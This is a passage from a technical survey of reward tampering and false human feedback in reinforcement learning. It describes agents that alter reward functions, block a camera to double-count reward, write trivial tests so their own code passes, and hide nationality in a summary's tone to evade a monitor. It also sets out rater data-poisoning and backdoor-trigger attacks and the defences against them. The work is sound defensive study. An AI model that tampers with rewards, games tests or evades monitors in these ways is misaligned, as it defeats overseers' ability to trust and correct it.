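Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process which people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance. This takes away much of what makes live feedback useful. A trial could do something close to this by collecting all its ratings before training starts, but the agents that played endless Pong rallies had learned from feedback collected that way. An easier precaution is to have the experimenter choose at random who rates what, and to keep the ratings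 of people who leave. The agent then can't select its raters, though it can still influence them.

### Interfering with the reward or its record

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input. An agent could do the first by changing the code that computes the reward or by steering the feedback that trains the reward function, and the second by covering a camera.

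A grid containing rocks and diamonds illustrates tampering with the reward function. The user wants diamonds, but the program mistakenly rewards rocks. Walking past the user corrects this mistake, and two other squares let the agent change the rewards itself. An ordinary reward-maximising agent sets the rewards for rocks and diamonds to +1 each and collects both.

One remedy is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by changing the function later. If such an agent foresees how a correction would change its future behaviour, it will avoid the user and keep collecting rocks, because the corrected agent would stop. If it plans as though its reward function will never change, it has no reason to avoid the user or alter the values, and it ends up collecting diamonds as intended. But it then does nothing to protect its reward function from accidental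 changes, and it can't prepare for corrections that it might have predicted.

This remedy assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. That can be true of a reward function written in code, but it can hardly be true when the reward depends on a participant's opinion, because a participant who changes their mind also acts differently.

Another approach treats feedback as evidence of what the user intends, so the agent gains nothing by forging it. The designer must then specify how feedback relates to the user's intentions, including feedback that the agent has corrupted. Everitt and colleagues add that such an agent benefits from learning more about the user and might do so in unwelcome ways, such as forceful questioning.

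*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of tampering with the record. On a small grid with two boxes, an agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the task when it detects a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one box to block the camera's view, then pushed both boxes into the hole and collected the reward twice.

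Trials with people often use a form to record users' ratings. A chat agent that steered annoyed users away from the form would raise its average rating without pleasing anyone any more than before. This tactic no longer works if the software shows the form at set times that the agent can't affect and logs every missing answer.

### Asking for approval in advance

If feedback arrives after an action, the action may already have affected the person who gives it. Trainers can avoid this by judging the proposed action instead of its result. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, describe a simple version in which the agent acts only after a person has scored its proposal. They call this impractical, and a fast robot couldn't wait for the scores.

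Their alternative separates the action the agent takes from the action the person judges. In each situation, the program draws two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one, and the person's feedback on the other trains the policy.

Suppose that doing the task deserves a score of 1 and pressing a certain button deserves 0, but that pressing the button adds 5 to whatever score arrives next. In ordinary training, the button earns 5 and the task earns 1, so the agent learns to press the button. Now separate the two draws and let the agent choose each action half the time. The button adds 2.5 on average, whichever action the person is judging, and the average scores are

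task: 1 + 2.5 = 3.5

button: 0 + 2.5 = 2.5

The task stays ahead by 1 no matter how often the agent presses the button. In a simulated three-dimensional world where a program supplied the approval, ordinary agents learned to tamper, while agents trained in this way avoided tampering and still did the task well.

The guarantee holds only if tampering adds the same amount to every score. Flattery might come close to this if it only puts a participant in a good mood, but not if it makes the participant approve of flattery. People must also judge actions they haven't seen and foresee their long-term effects. Without a further correction, one of the two algorithms that Uesato and colleagues tested could still learn to tamper.

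MONA (short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) also relies on foresight. The agent maximises only

r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. As in TAMER, there is no sum over future rewards, so the agent gains nothing now by setting up an easier evaluation for later. The important difference is that r_A must not depend on what actually happened. TAMER's trainers usually respond after seeing an action and may already be reacting to its effects.

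In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial test cases that its code could easily pass. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward but wrote code that did better on separate, harder tests.

In another test, a language model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The test was designed so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. Unlike the MONA model, the ordinary model learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and used the tone to decide.

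The protection disappeared when Farquhar and colleagues made approval depend on outcomes. They replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of passing each summary to a fixed copy of the decision-maker, and the summaries began to encode nationality again. But without outcomes in the feedback, an agent can't learn a good strategy whose value the overseer fails to foresee.

MONA also doesn't prevent flattery that increases approval within a single reply, and the agent can still benefit from misleading the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Liang and colleagues to reduce sycophancy by showing overseers the simulated outcome of an answer before they rate it. This could expose bad advice that sounds pleasant, but it would bring outcomes back into the feedback, which MONA has to exclude. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep relying on overseers' foresight and address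 flattery in other ways, such as giving overseers more help in judging each answer.

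## Participants who give false feedback on purpose

Adversarial feedback is feedback meant to make the agent learn something other than the intended goal. The damage it can do depends on how much of the feedback the attacker controls, what they can choose to rate, and what they want the agent to learn. Asking for approval in advance limits an agent's influence over the person judging it, but it does not help if that person wants the training to fail.

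### What an attacker controls

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) listed data poisoning by individual evaluators as a problem that better methods could solve, though they were unsure how feasible such attacks were. They were concerned about evaluators who can talk freely with a language model, because these evaluators choose the subject as well as the rating. An evaluator could prefer harmful answers only when a certain phrase appears, and the model might then behave normally until someone used that phrase.

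Someone other than a participant can also falsify feedback. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) considers a training platform that reverses people's choices on one topic before fitting the reward model. The agent would then learn the wrong preferences even if every rater were honest. Researchers who keep their own copy of the raw answers could at least find the changes.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that someone who can only flip the labels on existing comparisons has less freedom than someone who can add new ones. If the experimenter picks the clips and each person rates a fixed number, a dishonest rater can only flip labels. A dishonest live trainer can also decide when to give feedback and how much, and can see whether the lies are working by watching the agent learn.

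In a trial where ten people each give the same number of answers, one person controls 10 per cent of the feedback. One person can control more if people can respond as often as they like, as Cobot's User M did. The share of saboteurs also varies a lot by chance between small trials. If one person in twenty would sabotage a trial, 60 per cent of ten-person trials would have no saboteur, and in the rest at least a tenth of the participants would be saboteurs.

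An attacker who wants to ruin the agent's learning has to compete with honest feedback in most situations. Installing one bad behaviour takes less false feedback, because the attacker only has to outweigh the honest feedback about that behaviour. The agent can still do well at everything else.

### Flipping answers at random

Suppose that honest raters prefer clip A to clip B with probability p, and that an attacker flips a share ε of all comparisons, chosen at random. The probability that the data show a preference for A is then

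(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = p + ε(1 − 2p)

With p = 0.70 and ε = 0.1, the preference for A falls to 0.66. A stays ahead until ε reaches 0.5, where both options are equally likely to be chosen in every comparison. Above 0.5, the order reverses.

This calculation assumes unlimited data. With only 20 comparisons of A and B, the chance that B wins a majority rises from 1.7 per cent to 4.3 per cent when p falls from 0.70 to 0.66.

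Random flips can also change the best policy without reversing any single preference. Suppose raters compare single steps with a neutral step. They reject an unwanted step 95 per cent of the time and choose each of three helpful steps 70 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds, so the unwanted step is worth −2.94 and each helpful step is worth 0.85. A route with all four steps totals about −0.4, so a neutral route has a higher reward. If an attacker flips a random tenth of the answers, the values move towards zero, to −1.82 and 0.66. The total rises to about +0.2, so the agent takes the route with the unwanted step.

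Random flips in feedback shrink strong preferences more than weak ones, so an agent trained on that feedback may underestimate how bad an outcome is even when raters agreed it was bad.

### Reversing a preference in a rare case

An attacker who targets one kind of situation needs far fewer false answers. Suppose 20 of 1,000 comparisons concern a rare kind of case, and the raters chose the safe behaviour in 14 of them and the unsafe behaviour in six. Adding nine false answers, less than 1 per cent of the new total, gives the unsafe behaviour a majority of 15 to 14. If the attacker can change existing answers instead, flipping five gives it a majority of 11 to nine.

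Honest comparisons about other situations would correct false feedback about a rare case only if the reward model generalised from them to that case. The total number of comparisons is therefore a poor guide to how safe the data are.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* also gives certificates, which are proofs that no attack with up to K flips can succeed. In a simple majority vote, each flip narrows the lead by two, so four flips can turn a lead of eight into a tie but cannot reverse it.

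Assigning comparisons to raters at random makes the attack harder. If ten people each rate 100 of the 1,000 comparisons, each will see about two of the 20 that concern the rare case. One saboteur who flips both answers can only reduce the majority to 12 against eight. Reversing it would take three saboteurs, whereas one person who could choose which comparisons to rate could do it alone.

Participants can distort the result by choosing which questions to ask, even when every answer is honest. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) simulated this with data from LMArena, a website where people vote on language models' answers. In the simulation, a manipulator added votes on the kind of question that favoured one model, up to about 10 per cent of the votes in the dataset. The added votes were copies of existing ones, so a search for false answers might not have flagged them. The experiment concerned rankings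 rather than training, but a trial in which participants choose their own questions could produce similarly unbalanced data.

### Poisoning experiments with simulated attackers

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could change a language model for everyone. They simulated this attacker, who could choose the questions and ratings but could not write the model's answers. In the main experiments, the attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples, and the rest came from a public dataset. They trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, with KTO, a method that learns from individual good and bad ratings.

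| What the attacker promoted | False option chosen in two-choice questions | Result in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up facts about an invented animal | 5% before; 51% or 65% after, depending on the version of the attack | Model went back to its original answers |
| False financial news | 34% before; 80.7% after | Model went back to its original answers |
| An insecure way of writing code | 53% after | Insecure code in 60% of answers |

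The model's score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so that test would not have revealed the attack.

For the financial news, the number of false examples mattered more than their share of the data. With 100 false examples among about 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false option 73 per cent of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the false ratings all push the model in one direction, and that honest ratings on other subjects do little to counter this.

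The two-choice results look stronger than they are, since guessing would give 50 per cent. A model that picks the false animal fact 51 per cent of the time no longer favours the truth, but it does not clearly favour the false claim either. The open-ended results are a better guide to what users would see. The made-up facts seldom appeared in those answers, and even when the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 examples, only 16 per cent contained the false claim. The code attack worked better, perhaps because it strengthened an ability the model already had.

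The attack's effect also depended on the training method. Hillel and colleagues describe it as comparably effective under DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains the model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. However, the effects they report for DPO, 11 per cent in two-choice questions and 5 per cent in open-ended answers, are much smaller than the KTO results for the invented animal. The experiments therefore don't show that all preference training is equally vulnerable.

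When an agent learns while it collects feedback, early lies can affect what it tries later. In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues simulated an agent on an 11-by-11 grid, with no human participants. Moving right had the highest average reward, 0.8, and moving down had the lowest, 0.2. An attacker who could intercept and change the comparisons the agent learned from made it learn to move down.

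The number of comparisons the attacker had to change grew more slowly than the length of training, because the agent tried the other directions less often as they came to look worse. A trial with a low share of false answers overall can therefore have a high share at the start, when the agent is deciding what to explore.

Yang and colleagues also tested a defence that raises the estimated reward of behaviour that compares poorly, so that the agent keeps trying it. The agent then chose the best move 97.72 per cent of the time, the same as without an attack. But the designer must know the maximum number of comparisons the attacker can change for each move, and no method works if there is no limit. With the simulation's settings, their formula requires about eight trillion comparisons for each move the agent asks about, and allows the attacker to change fewer than one in a million. The result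 shows that a defence is possible in principle, but this one would not protect a trial with ten raters.

Other studies make different assumptions about the attacker. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) added poisoned comparisons to two large datasets, where they made up 4.6 per cent of the preference pairs in one of the two. Hillel and colleagues note that such work typically assumes an attacker who controls both the question and the answer, which few participants could do. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analysed mathematically how an attacker could add false preferences, but only for models with a simple linear or log-linear form, so it does not show whether the attacks would work on other models.

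### Hostile users of public chatbots

Microsoft's Tay is a well-known early example of a public chatbot that attracted hostile users. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it posted offensive messages. The public details of how Tay learned are too sparse to show whether false feedback changed its later behaviour. A chatbot can also post offensive text by repeating or imitating what a user has just written, without any change in its reward. Tay is therefore better evidence that people will try to corrupt a chatbot than that they can do it through a reward signal.

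*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the chatbots Tay and Xiaoice as examples of how hostile behaviour can differ between settings. Their work was part of a project at Meta AI, whose chatbot BlenderBot 3 went online in August 2022. According to *BlenderBot 3* (2022), adults in the United States could give each message a thumbs up or down and choose a reason for disliking it. The researchers planned to collect and filter this feedback before retraining the model, instead of changing its reward with each click. This gave them time to look for false ratings.

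In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5 per cent of its messages, a cut-off they describe as relatively arbitrary. They counted 26 per cent of the conversations as adversarial and put the share of people who had such conversations at about 30 per cent.

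Someone who insults a chatbot can still rate it honestly, so that figure is not the share of false feedback. To check the ratings, Xu and colleagues had three paid workers judge whether each of the bot's messages was good. In ordinary conversations, the workers approved of 91.7 per cent of the messages that users had liked and 84.8 per cent of those without a rating. In adversarial conversations, the figures were 80.9 and 76.6 per cent. Likes therefore still indicated quality in adversarial conversations, but less strongly.

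Hostile users' complaints were sometimes as accurate as those of other users. Among messages that users marked as off topic, the workers considered 38.8 per cent good in ordinary conversations and 35.6 per cent in adversarial ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback from adversarial conversations may be genuine. Their reported rates also imply that these conversations supplied only about a fifth of all feedback, because people in them used the feedback buttons less often.

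Even in ordinary conversations, the workers approved of 44 per cent of the messages that users had marked as inappropriate, so disagreement with other raters is weak evidence that someone is lying.

### Filtering out trolls

Ju and colleagues tested ways to discount trolls, their name for users who behave badly or give false labels. They used 200 training messages from about 20 simulated users, close to the size of a small trial. The task was to learn whether a message was safe or unsafe. In the main test, half of the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80 per cent of the time, so about 40 per cent of the labels were false. The messages were real, but the researchers simulated the trolls' behaviour.

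Their filters first divide the data into several parts. For each part, a model trained on the others predicts the labels. One filter removes every label that disagrees with the prediction. Another removes all of a user's labels if too many of them disagree, and a combined version removes the worst users and the remaining suspicious labels.

A softer filter gives each label the score

αf + (1 − α)g

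where f is the probability that the model assigns to the user's label, g is the average of f over the same user's other labels, and α sets how much weight the single label gets. Suppose that α is 0.5 and a label has an f of 0.6. If the user's other labels average 0.9, the score is 0.75. If they average 0.2, it is 0.4, and a filter with a cut-off of 0.5 would remove the label.

The table gives the classifier's error rate after training. The last column covers trolls who submitted only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise and always marked them as safe.

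| Method | No trolls | Half trolls, mostly false labels | Half trolls, unsafe messages marked safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Soft filter | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Remove troll data using the true answers | 4% | 8% | 5% |

The combined filter did best against ordinary trolls. It found 83 per cent of the troll examples, but 46 per cent of what it removed was not troll data. A small trial using it would lose a good deal of honest feedback and could exclude participants with unusual but sincere views. Removing users entirely did worse than removing single labels, partly because even these trolls sometimes gave correct answers.

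All the filters in the table made matters worse when trolls marked difficult unsafe messages as safe. Ju and colleagues think one reason is that the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages. The model that checked the labels had learned from the same false data and could easily reproduce its errors. Similarly, in the rare case with 20 comparisons where false answers outnumber honest ones, a filter that favours the majority would keep the false answers. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) cites a method that looks for flipped labels by comparing each example with its nearest neighbours, which would have the same problem if most of the neighbours also had false labels.

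The filters have had less effect on real feedback. Ju and colleagues tested the soft filter on 527 messages from BlenderBot 3's users, and it identified poor messages better than a filter that judged each message separately. These messages had no ratings from the users, so the test covered bad behaviour in conversation and not false feedback.

Xu and colleagues then removed the ratings of suspicious users from BlenderBot 3's actual data, which raised the reward model's accuracy from 80.7 to 82.0 per cent. A reward model trained on 22,928 ratings from paid workers reached 88.8 per cent, even though users had supplied 94,428. The comparison favours the paid workers, because paid workers also labelled the test messages. Even so, it suggests that a modest number of carefully collected ratings can train a more accurate reward model than a large number of doubtful ones, even after filtering.

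### Sabotage in laboratory trials

A brief literature search found no documented case of a participant sabotaging a small laboratory trial by giving false feedback. Laboratory participants are usually easier to identify than visitors to a public website, and payment may give them a reason to cooperate. But researchers would also miss a saboteur whose feedback looked like that of someone who had misunderstood the task. Even if they confirmed that none of 40 participants had lied, the true rate of sabotage could still be as high as about 7 per cent (the 95 per cent confidence limit).

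*Morphology dictates a robot's ability to ground crowd-proposed language* (Mahoor, Felag and Bongard, 2017) describes an open trial that gave strangers more opportunity to give false feedback. For 31 days, anyone watching on the streaming site Twitch could suggest commands for simulated robots and reward or punish the results. The description of the voting and data preparation does not mention sabotage, but deliberately false votes would have been hard to distinguish from mistaken or careless ones. A network delay could assign a vote to the wrong robot, and viewers earned a point for every command or vote, whatever it was, so some may have voted carelessly.

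Researchers could ask some participants to give false feedback to test their safeguards, but people do not always keep to such a role. In *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games* (2019), participants tried to pull objects from a robot's grip so that it would learn to hold them more firmly, but one of them began helping the robot later in the session. These participants physically resisted the robot rather than giving it false ratings, but a test with acted sabotage would have the same problem. If a participant starts giving honest feedback without telling the researchers, a safeguard can appear to have worked when there was no false feedback left to stop.

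## Careless and strategic raters, and how to pool ratings that cannot all be trusted

A rater can give false feedback without wanting the training to fail. Online workers may rush or hand the job to a language model, since they earn the same either way. Others care about the result and exaggerate their ratings to push the agent towards their own preferences. With ten raters, an experimenter can rarely tell these people from honest ones, so the method for combining ratings has to work even when some are false.

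### Raters who rush or delegate

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early estimate of how many online workers delegate their work to language models. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise texts and estimated, from keystrokes and a program that recognises machine-written text, that 33 to 46 per cent had used a model.

More recent figures vary widely by recruitment platform. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave 250 people a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, and recorded what they typed, copied and pasted. They flagged anyone who copied questions and pasted in outside text, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using a language model. In the basic version of the survey, they flagged 8 per cent of participants on Prolific and 83.7 per cent on Mechanical Turk.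 Xu and Malkin could not confirm which participants had used a language model.

Asking people not to use AI may help. Xu and Malkin flagged none of the 50 Prolific participants whose survey included this request and only four of 50 without it, so the difference could be chance. On Mechanical Turk, they tried blocking copy and paste but still suspected at least 27.5 per cent of participants of using a language model, and 29.4 per cent gave worthless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies.

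Those figures are for written answers, but most raters in a trial only click. Language models of the time correctly answered the survey's multiple-choice comprehension question, but only 67.4 per cent of the flagged participants did, compared with 90.9 per cent of the others. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used a language model for the writing and clicked carelessly through the rest. Delegated answers were also more similar in meaning than the others, so raters who delegate may make the same mistakes.

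Researchers may not notice any of this. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers online reported seeing machine-written ones. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60 per cent did.

Raters who pay attention can still contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets in which the same people had rated identical or similar items. One person rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 points. Another gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 points for harm and a reworded version 0. When the same person rated two prompts that meant the same thing, the harm ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often construct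 a judgement on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

Random clicking does limited damage to comparisons. If raters prefer clip A with probability p and a share s of all answers is random, A wins with probability

(1 − s)p + s/2

If a careful rater picks A with probability p = 0.70, and a share s = 0.3 of all answers are random, A is chosen 64% of the time. Given enough data, A stays ahead unless every answer is random. A rater who always picks the clip on the left does no more harm than one who answers at random, provided that the software shuffles the sides. A live trainer who always presses "good" is more dangerous, because the agent can then earn more reward by never reaching the goal.

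### Raters who exaggerate

Suppose ten people say how fast a robot should move, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the robot uses the average. Nine of the answers average 5, and the tenth person wants 5.5. An honest answer would give a speed of 5.05, but an answer of 10 would give the 5.5 this person wants.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analysed strategic raters. Each of k raters has a true reward function, which is a weighted sum of features such as speed and quietness. Each compares n fixed pairs of clips and may answer as though they had different weights. The designer wants the policy with the highest average return across the raters. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can expect to gain by using false weights, whatever the others do.

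Their proof that an existing method fails this test uses two raters, and a cleaning robot can stand in for the abstract features. Ann values only speed and Ben only quietness. Routine A scores 0.5 on both, while routine B scores 0.75 for speed and 0 for quietness. If both answer honestly, the totals are

A: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1

B: 0.75 + 0 = 0.75

and the robot learns A, which is worth 0.5 to Ann. Now Ann pretends to dislike quietness as much as she likes speed. Her reported value for A drops to 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins. Ann gets 0.75 and Ben gets nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, one such rater can make the learned policy almost arbitrarily bad.

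Raters can exaggerate through comparisons too. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes an argument that standard training on comparisons works like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option a point for every rival a voter ranks below it. Suppose three raters prefer A to B to C, and two prefer B to A to C. A has 8 points, B has 7 and C has none. If those two falsely rank A below C, A drops to 6 and B wins. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that raters can shift what a model learns by reporting stronger preferences than they hold.

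Removing every incentive to misreport can greatly reduce the average return. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average return, where k is the number of raters. The proof treats training as an election. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one particular voter or only ever choose between the same two options. Suppose the rule always follows Ann, one of ten raters. Ann values one policy at 1 and a second at 0.99, while the others value the first at 0 and the second at 1. The rule picks the first policy, which averages 0.1, although the second averages 0.999.

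Exaggeration is easier to prevent if the designer can adjust each feature separately. The robot could use the median of the requested speeds instead of the average. With an odd number of people, the median is one person's answer. If it is 5, someone who wants 5.5 gains nothing by answering 10, because the median stays at 5. Answering less than 5 could only lower the median, moving it further from what they want. With ten people, the robot could use the lower of the two middle answers, since averaging them could let someone gain by exaggerating.

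Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, that extends this idea to several features. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's answers most probable.) The program fits weights to each rater separately and works out how far the true weights could plausibly be from the fitted ones. It uses that uncertainty to find the possible median weights for each feature across raters. It then chooses the policy whose return is best under the least favourable of these medians.

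With d features, a rater can gain at most about √(d/n) by lying, so the temptation shrinks as each person answers more comparisons. The loss compared with the best policy is at most about

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

Both expressions leave out constants, logarithms and factors for how well the clips cover the possible policies. With five features, ten raters and 100 comparisons each, the two terms in the loss are about 0.7 and 2.2. If returns run from 0 to 1, the loss cannot exceed 1 anyway, so a bound of this size is uninformative. Lowering the second term to 0.1 would take 50,000 comparisons per person. The method may do better in practice than this bound, but the proof gives little assurance that it will work in a small trial. The proof also assumes that the designer knows the relevant features and can produce any combination of them.

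Payments could also encourage honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists several schemes, including output agreement, in which raters earn money when their answers match. But a rater with unusual tastes can lose money by being honest. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

### Sums, averages and medians

Nine raters each give an action −0.2 once. A tenth likes it and presses +1 five times.

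| Way of pooling | Result |
|---|---|
| Sum of all 14 ratings | +3.2 |
| Average of all 14 ratings | +0.23 |
| Average of the ten per-person averages | −0.08 |
| Median of the ten per-person averages | −0.2 |

If each press counts as reward, one enthusiast who presses repeatedly can outweigh nine people who mildly dislike the action. Averaging each person's ratings first removes the advantage of pressing more often, and taking the median of those averages also removes the advantage of giving an extreme rating.

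Capping the number of presses that count from each person is a compromise. With a cap of two, the sum is −1.8 + 2 = +0.2, which is still positive, while a cap of one brings it to −0.8. The cap therefore has to be close to what an ordinary participant gives, so it discards most of the feedback from the keenest ones. A cap of 20 would have discarded 574 of the 594 responses from Cobot's User M. Cobot avoided this by learning a separate value function for each user. Caps also fail if one person can open several accounts. In Xu and Malkin's basic survey on Mechanical Turk, 40.8 per cent of participants had closely related internet addresses, a possible sign of coordination.

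Statisticians describe robustness by the breakdown point, the smallest share of false values that can move a result as far as an attacker likes. A single false value can move an average without limit, but moving a median that way takes half of the values. The difference still matters on a scale from −1 to +1, where no result can move very far. In the example, four people at +1 would leave the median at −0.2, but a fifth would raise it to +0.4.

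The median can give the wrong answer even when the share of liars is below its breakdown point. Suppose six honest ratings are −0.5, −0.4, −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a median of −0.15. Four liars who rate the action +1 raise the median of all ten ratings to +0.2. They can't push it above the highest honest rating, but they can change its sign because the honest raters disagreed about whether the action was good.

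Medians can also create a positive circuit where there was none. Suppose three trainers rate a loop of three steps, and each gives −1 to a different step and +0.5 to the other two. Each trainer's feedback adds up to zero over a lap, but the median for each step is +0.5, so the pooled reward totals +1.5 per lap. Averaging would have kept the total at zero. An experimenter who uses medians should therefore check the pooled reward for positive circuits, even if no individual trainer's feedback contains one.

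A median needs several ratings of the same situation. Ten live trainers may each see the agent in different situations, and the median of a single rating is just that rating. Kleine Buening and colleagues fit a reward model to each person, which allows a comparison, but the program must then estimate how each person would have rated situations they never saw.

### Estimating each rater's reliability

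Medians treat a careful rater and a careless one alike. The Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979, instead estimates how often each rater makes each kind of mistake. Let π_k be the share of items whose true label is k, and θ_m(z | k) the probability that rater m gives label z to such an item. If the raters make their mistakes independently, then

P(true label is k) ∝ π_k × θ₁(z₁ | k) × θ₂(z₂ | k) × …

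Suppose "good" and "bad" are equally common. Two raters who are right 60 per cent of the time call a clip good, and one who is right 90 per cent of the time calls it bad. The probability of these ratings is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036 if the clip is good and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144 if it is bad. The probability that the clip is bad is therefore 80 per cent, although most raters called it good.

The experimenter doesn't know the error rates at the start, so the program first guesses the true labels, for instance by majority vote, and counts how often each rater disagrees with them. It uses these error rates to revise the labels, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the equations and recommends the model when several raters have labelled the same items and may have different systematic biases.

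*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated three to seven votes per item and found that Dawid–Skene was six to seven percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. The advantage was 3.0 to 3.5 points when no rater was adversarial, and 8.7 to 10.8 points when raters missed true cases more often than they raised false alarms. Dawid–Skene can represent this asymmetry, unlike a model with one reliability score per rater.

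For comparisons, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give each rater a reliability β between −1 and 1. Rater s prefers A to B with probability

exp(β_s r_A) / (exp(β_s r_A) + exp(β_s r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two items. With β = 1 this is the Bradley–Terry model, with β = 0 the rater chooses at random, and with β = −1 the rater tends to pick the worse item. The program estimates the rewards and reliabilities together. An answer from someone with a negative β then counts as evidence for the item they rejected.

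Shejole and colleagues tested whether estimating workers' reliability helps, using 250,249 judgments in which 4,091 workers chose the older of two people in photographs. A model that estimated reliability ordered 79.21 per cent of pairs correctly, barely more than the 79.01 per cent for ordinary Bradley–Terry. One reason may be that the people who collected the data had already removed workers who failed on obvious pairs. The benefit became clear when the researchers added simulated spammers, up to 44.4 per cent of all workers. Ordinary Bradley–Terry then became much less accurate, while the models that estimated reliability remained the most accurate.

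Policy shaping has a similar parameter, C, the probability that a trainer's label is correct. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, report that their method copes with infrequent and inconsistent feedback. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) notes that their comparisons used simulated feedback and that later researchers validated the method on human trainers. With several trainers, each can have their own C, and the odds that an action is right become

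(C₁ / (1 − C₁))^Δ₁ × (C₂ / (1 − C₂))^Δ₂ × …

where Δ is again the number of a trainer's "right" labels minus "wrong" ones. Suppose that a trainer with C = 0.8 calls an action wrong and a saboteur with C = 0.2 calls it right. The odds are ¼ × ¼, or 1 to 16, so the saboteur's label has made the program more confident of the honest verdict. A program that assumed C = 0.8 for both would be left with even odds.

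*Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) estimated C for each of eight simulated trainers, whose true values ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, in a five-by-five version of Pac-Man. The estimates moved towards the true values, and the agent did better than with one fixed value for everyone. Once the program knew that a trainer was always wrong, that trainer was as useful as one who was always right. Trainers with values near 0.5 were the least useful. Collecting more labels from a poor trainer doesn't solve the problem. In simulations for *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019), extra advice slightly lowered the agent's reward when the advice was unreliable. *Multi-trainer Interactive Reinforcement Learning System* (2022) describes a program that asks more trainers about situations where earlier feedback seems unreliable.

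People's reliability can vary between situations, unlike that of simulated trainers. Suppose that a participant answers 95 of 100 comparisons honestly and lies about the other five, which all concern one rare situation. A simple reliability model weights each answer in proportion to log(C / (1 − C)), where C is the rater's accuracy. This participant, at 95 per cent accuracy, gets a weight of 2.94, while an honest rater who is right 80 per cent of the time gets 1.39. The liar therefore outweighs two honest raters in the rare situation, because the weight is based on accuracy across all the comparisons.

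Mistakes that several raters share cause a similar problem. If three of five raters ask the same language model for their ratings, they will agree with one another, and Dawid–Skene may count them as the most reliable.

Small samples make all these estimates rough. If a rater is right on 14 of 20 items, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their true accuracy runs from 46 to 88 per cent, so the experimenter can't rule out that they were guessing.

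Reversing the sign of every reward and every β leaves the probability of each answer unchanged. The equations therefore fit the data equally well whether most raters are honest or most are adversaries and the few dissenters are right. Choosing between the two requires either assuming that most raters mean well or using some items whose answers are known. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark of labelled videos, takes the second approach and scores each annotator's errors against a trusted set of items.

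### What no pooling rule can do

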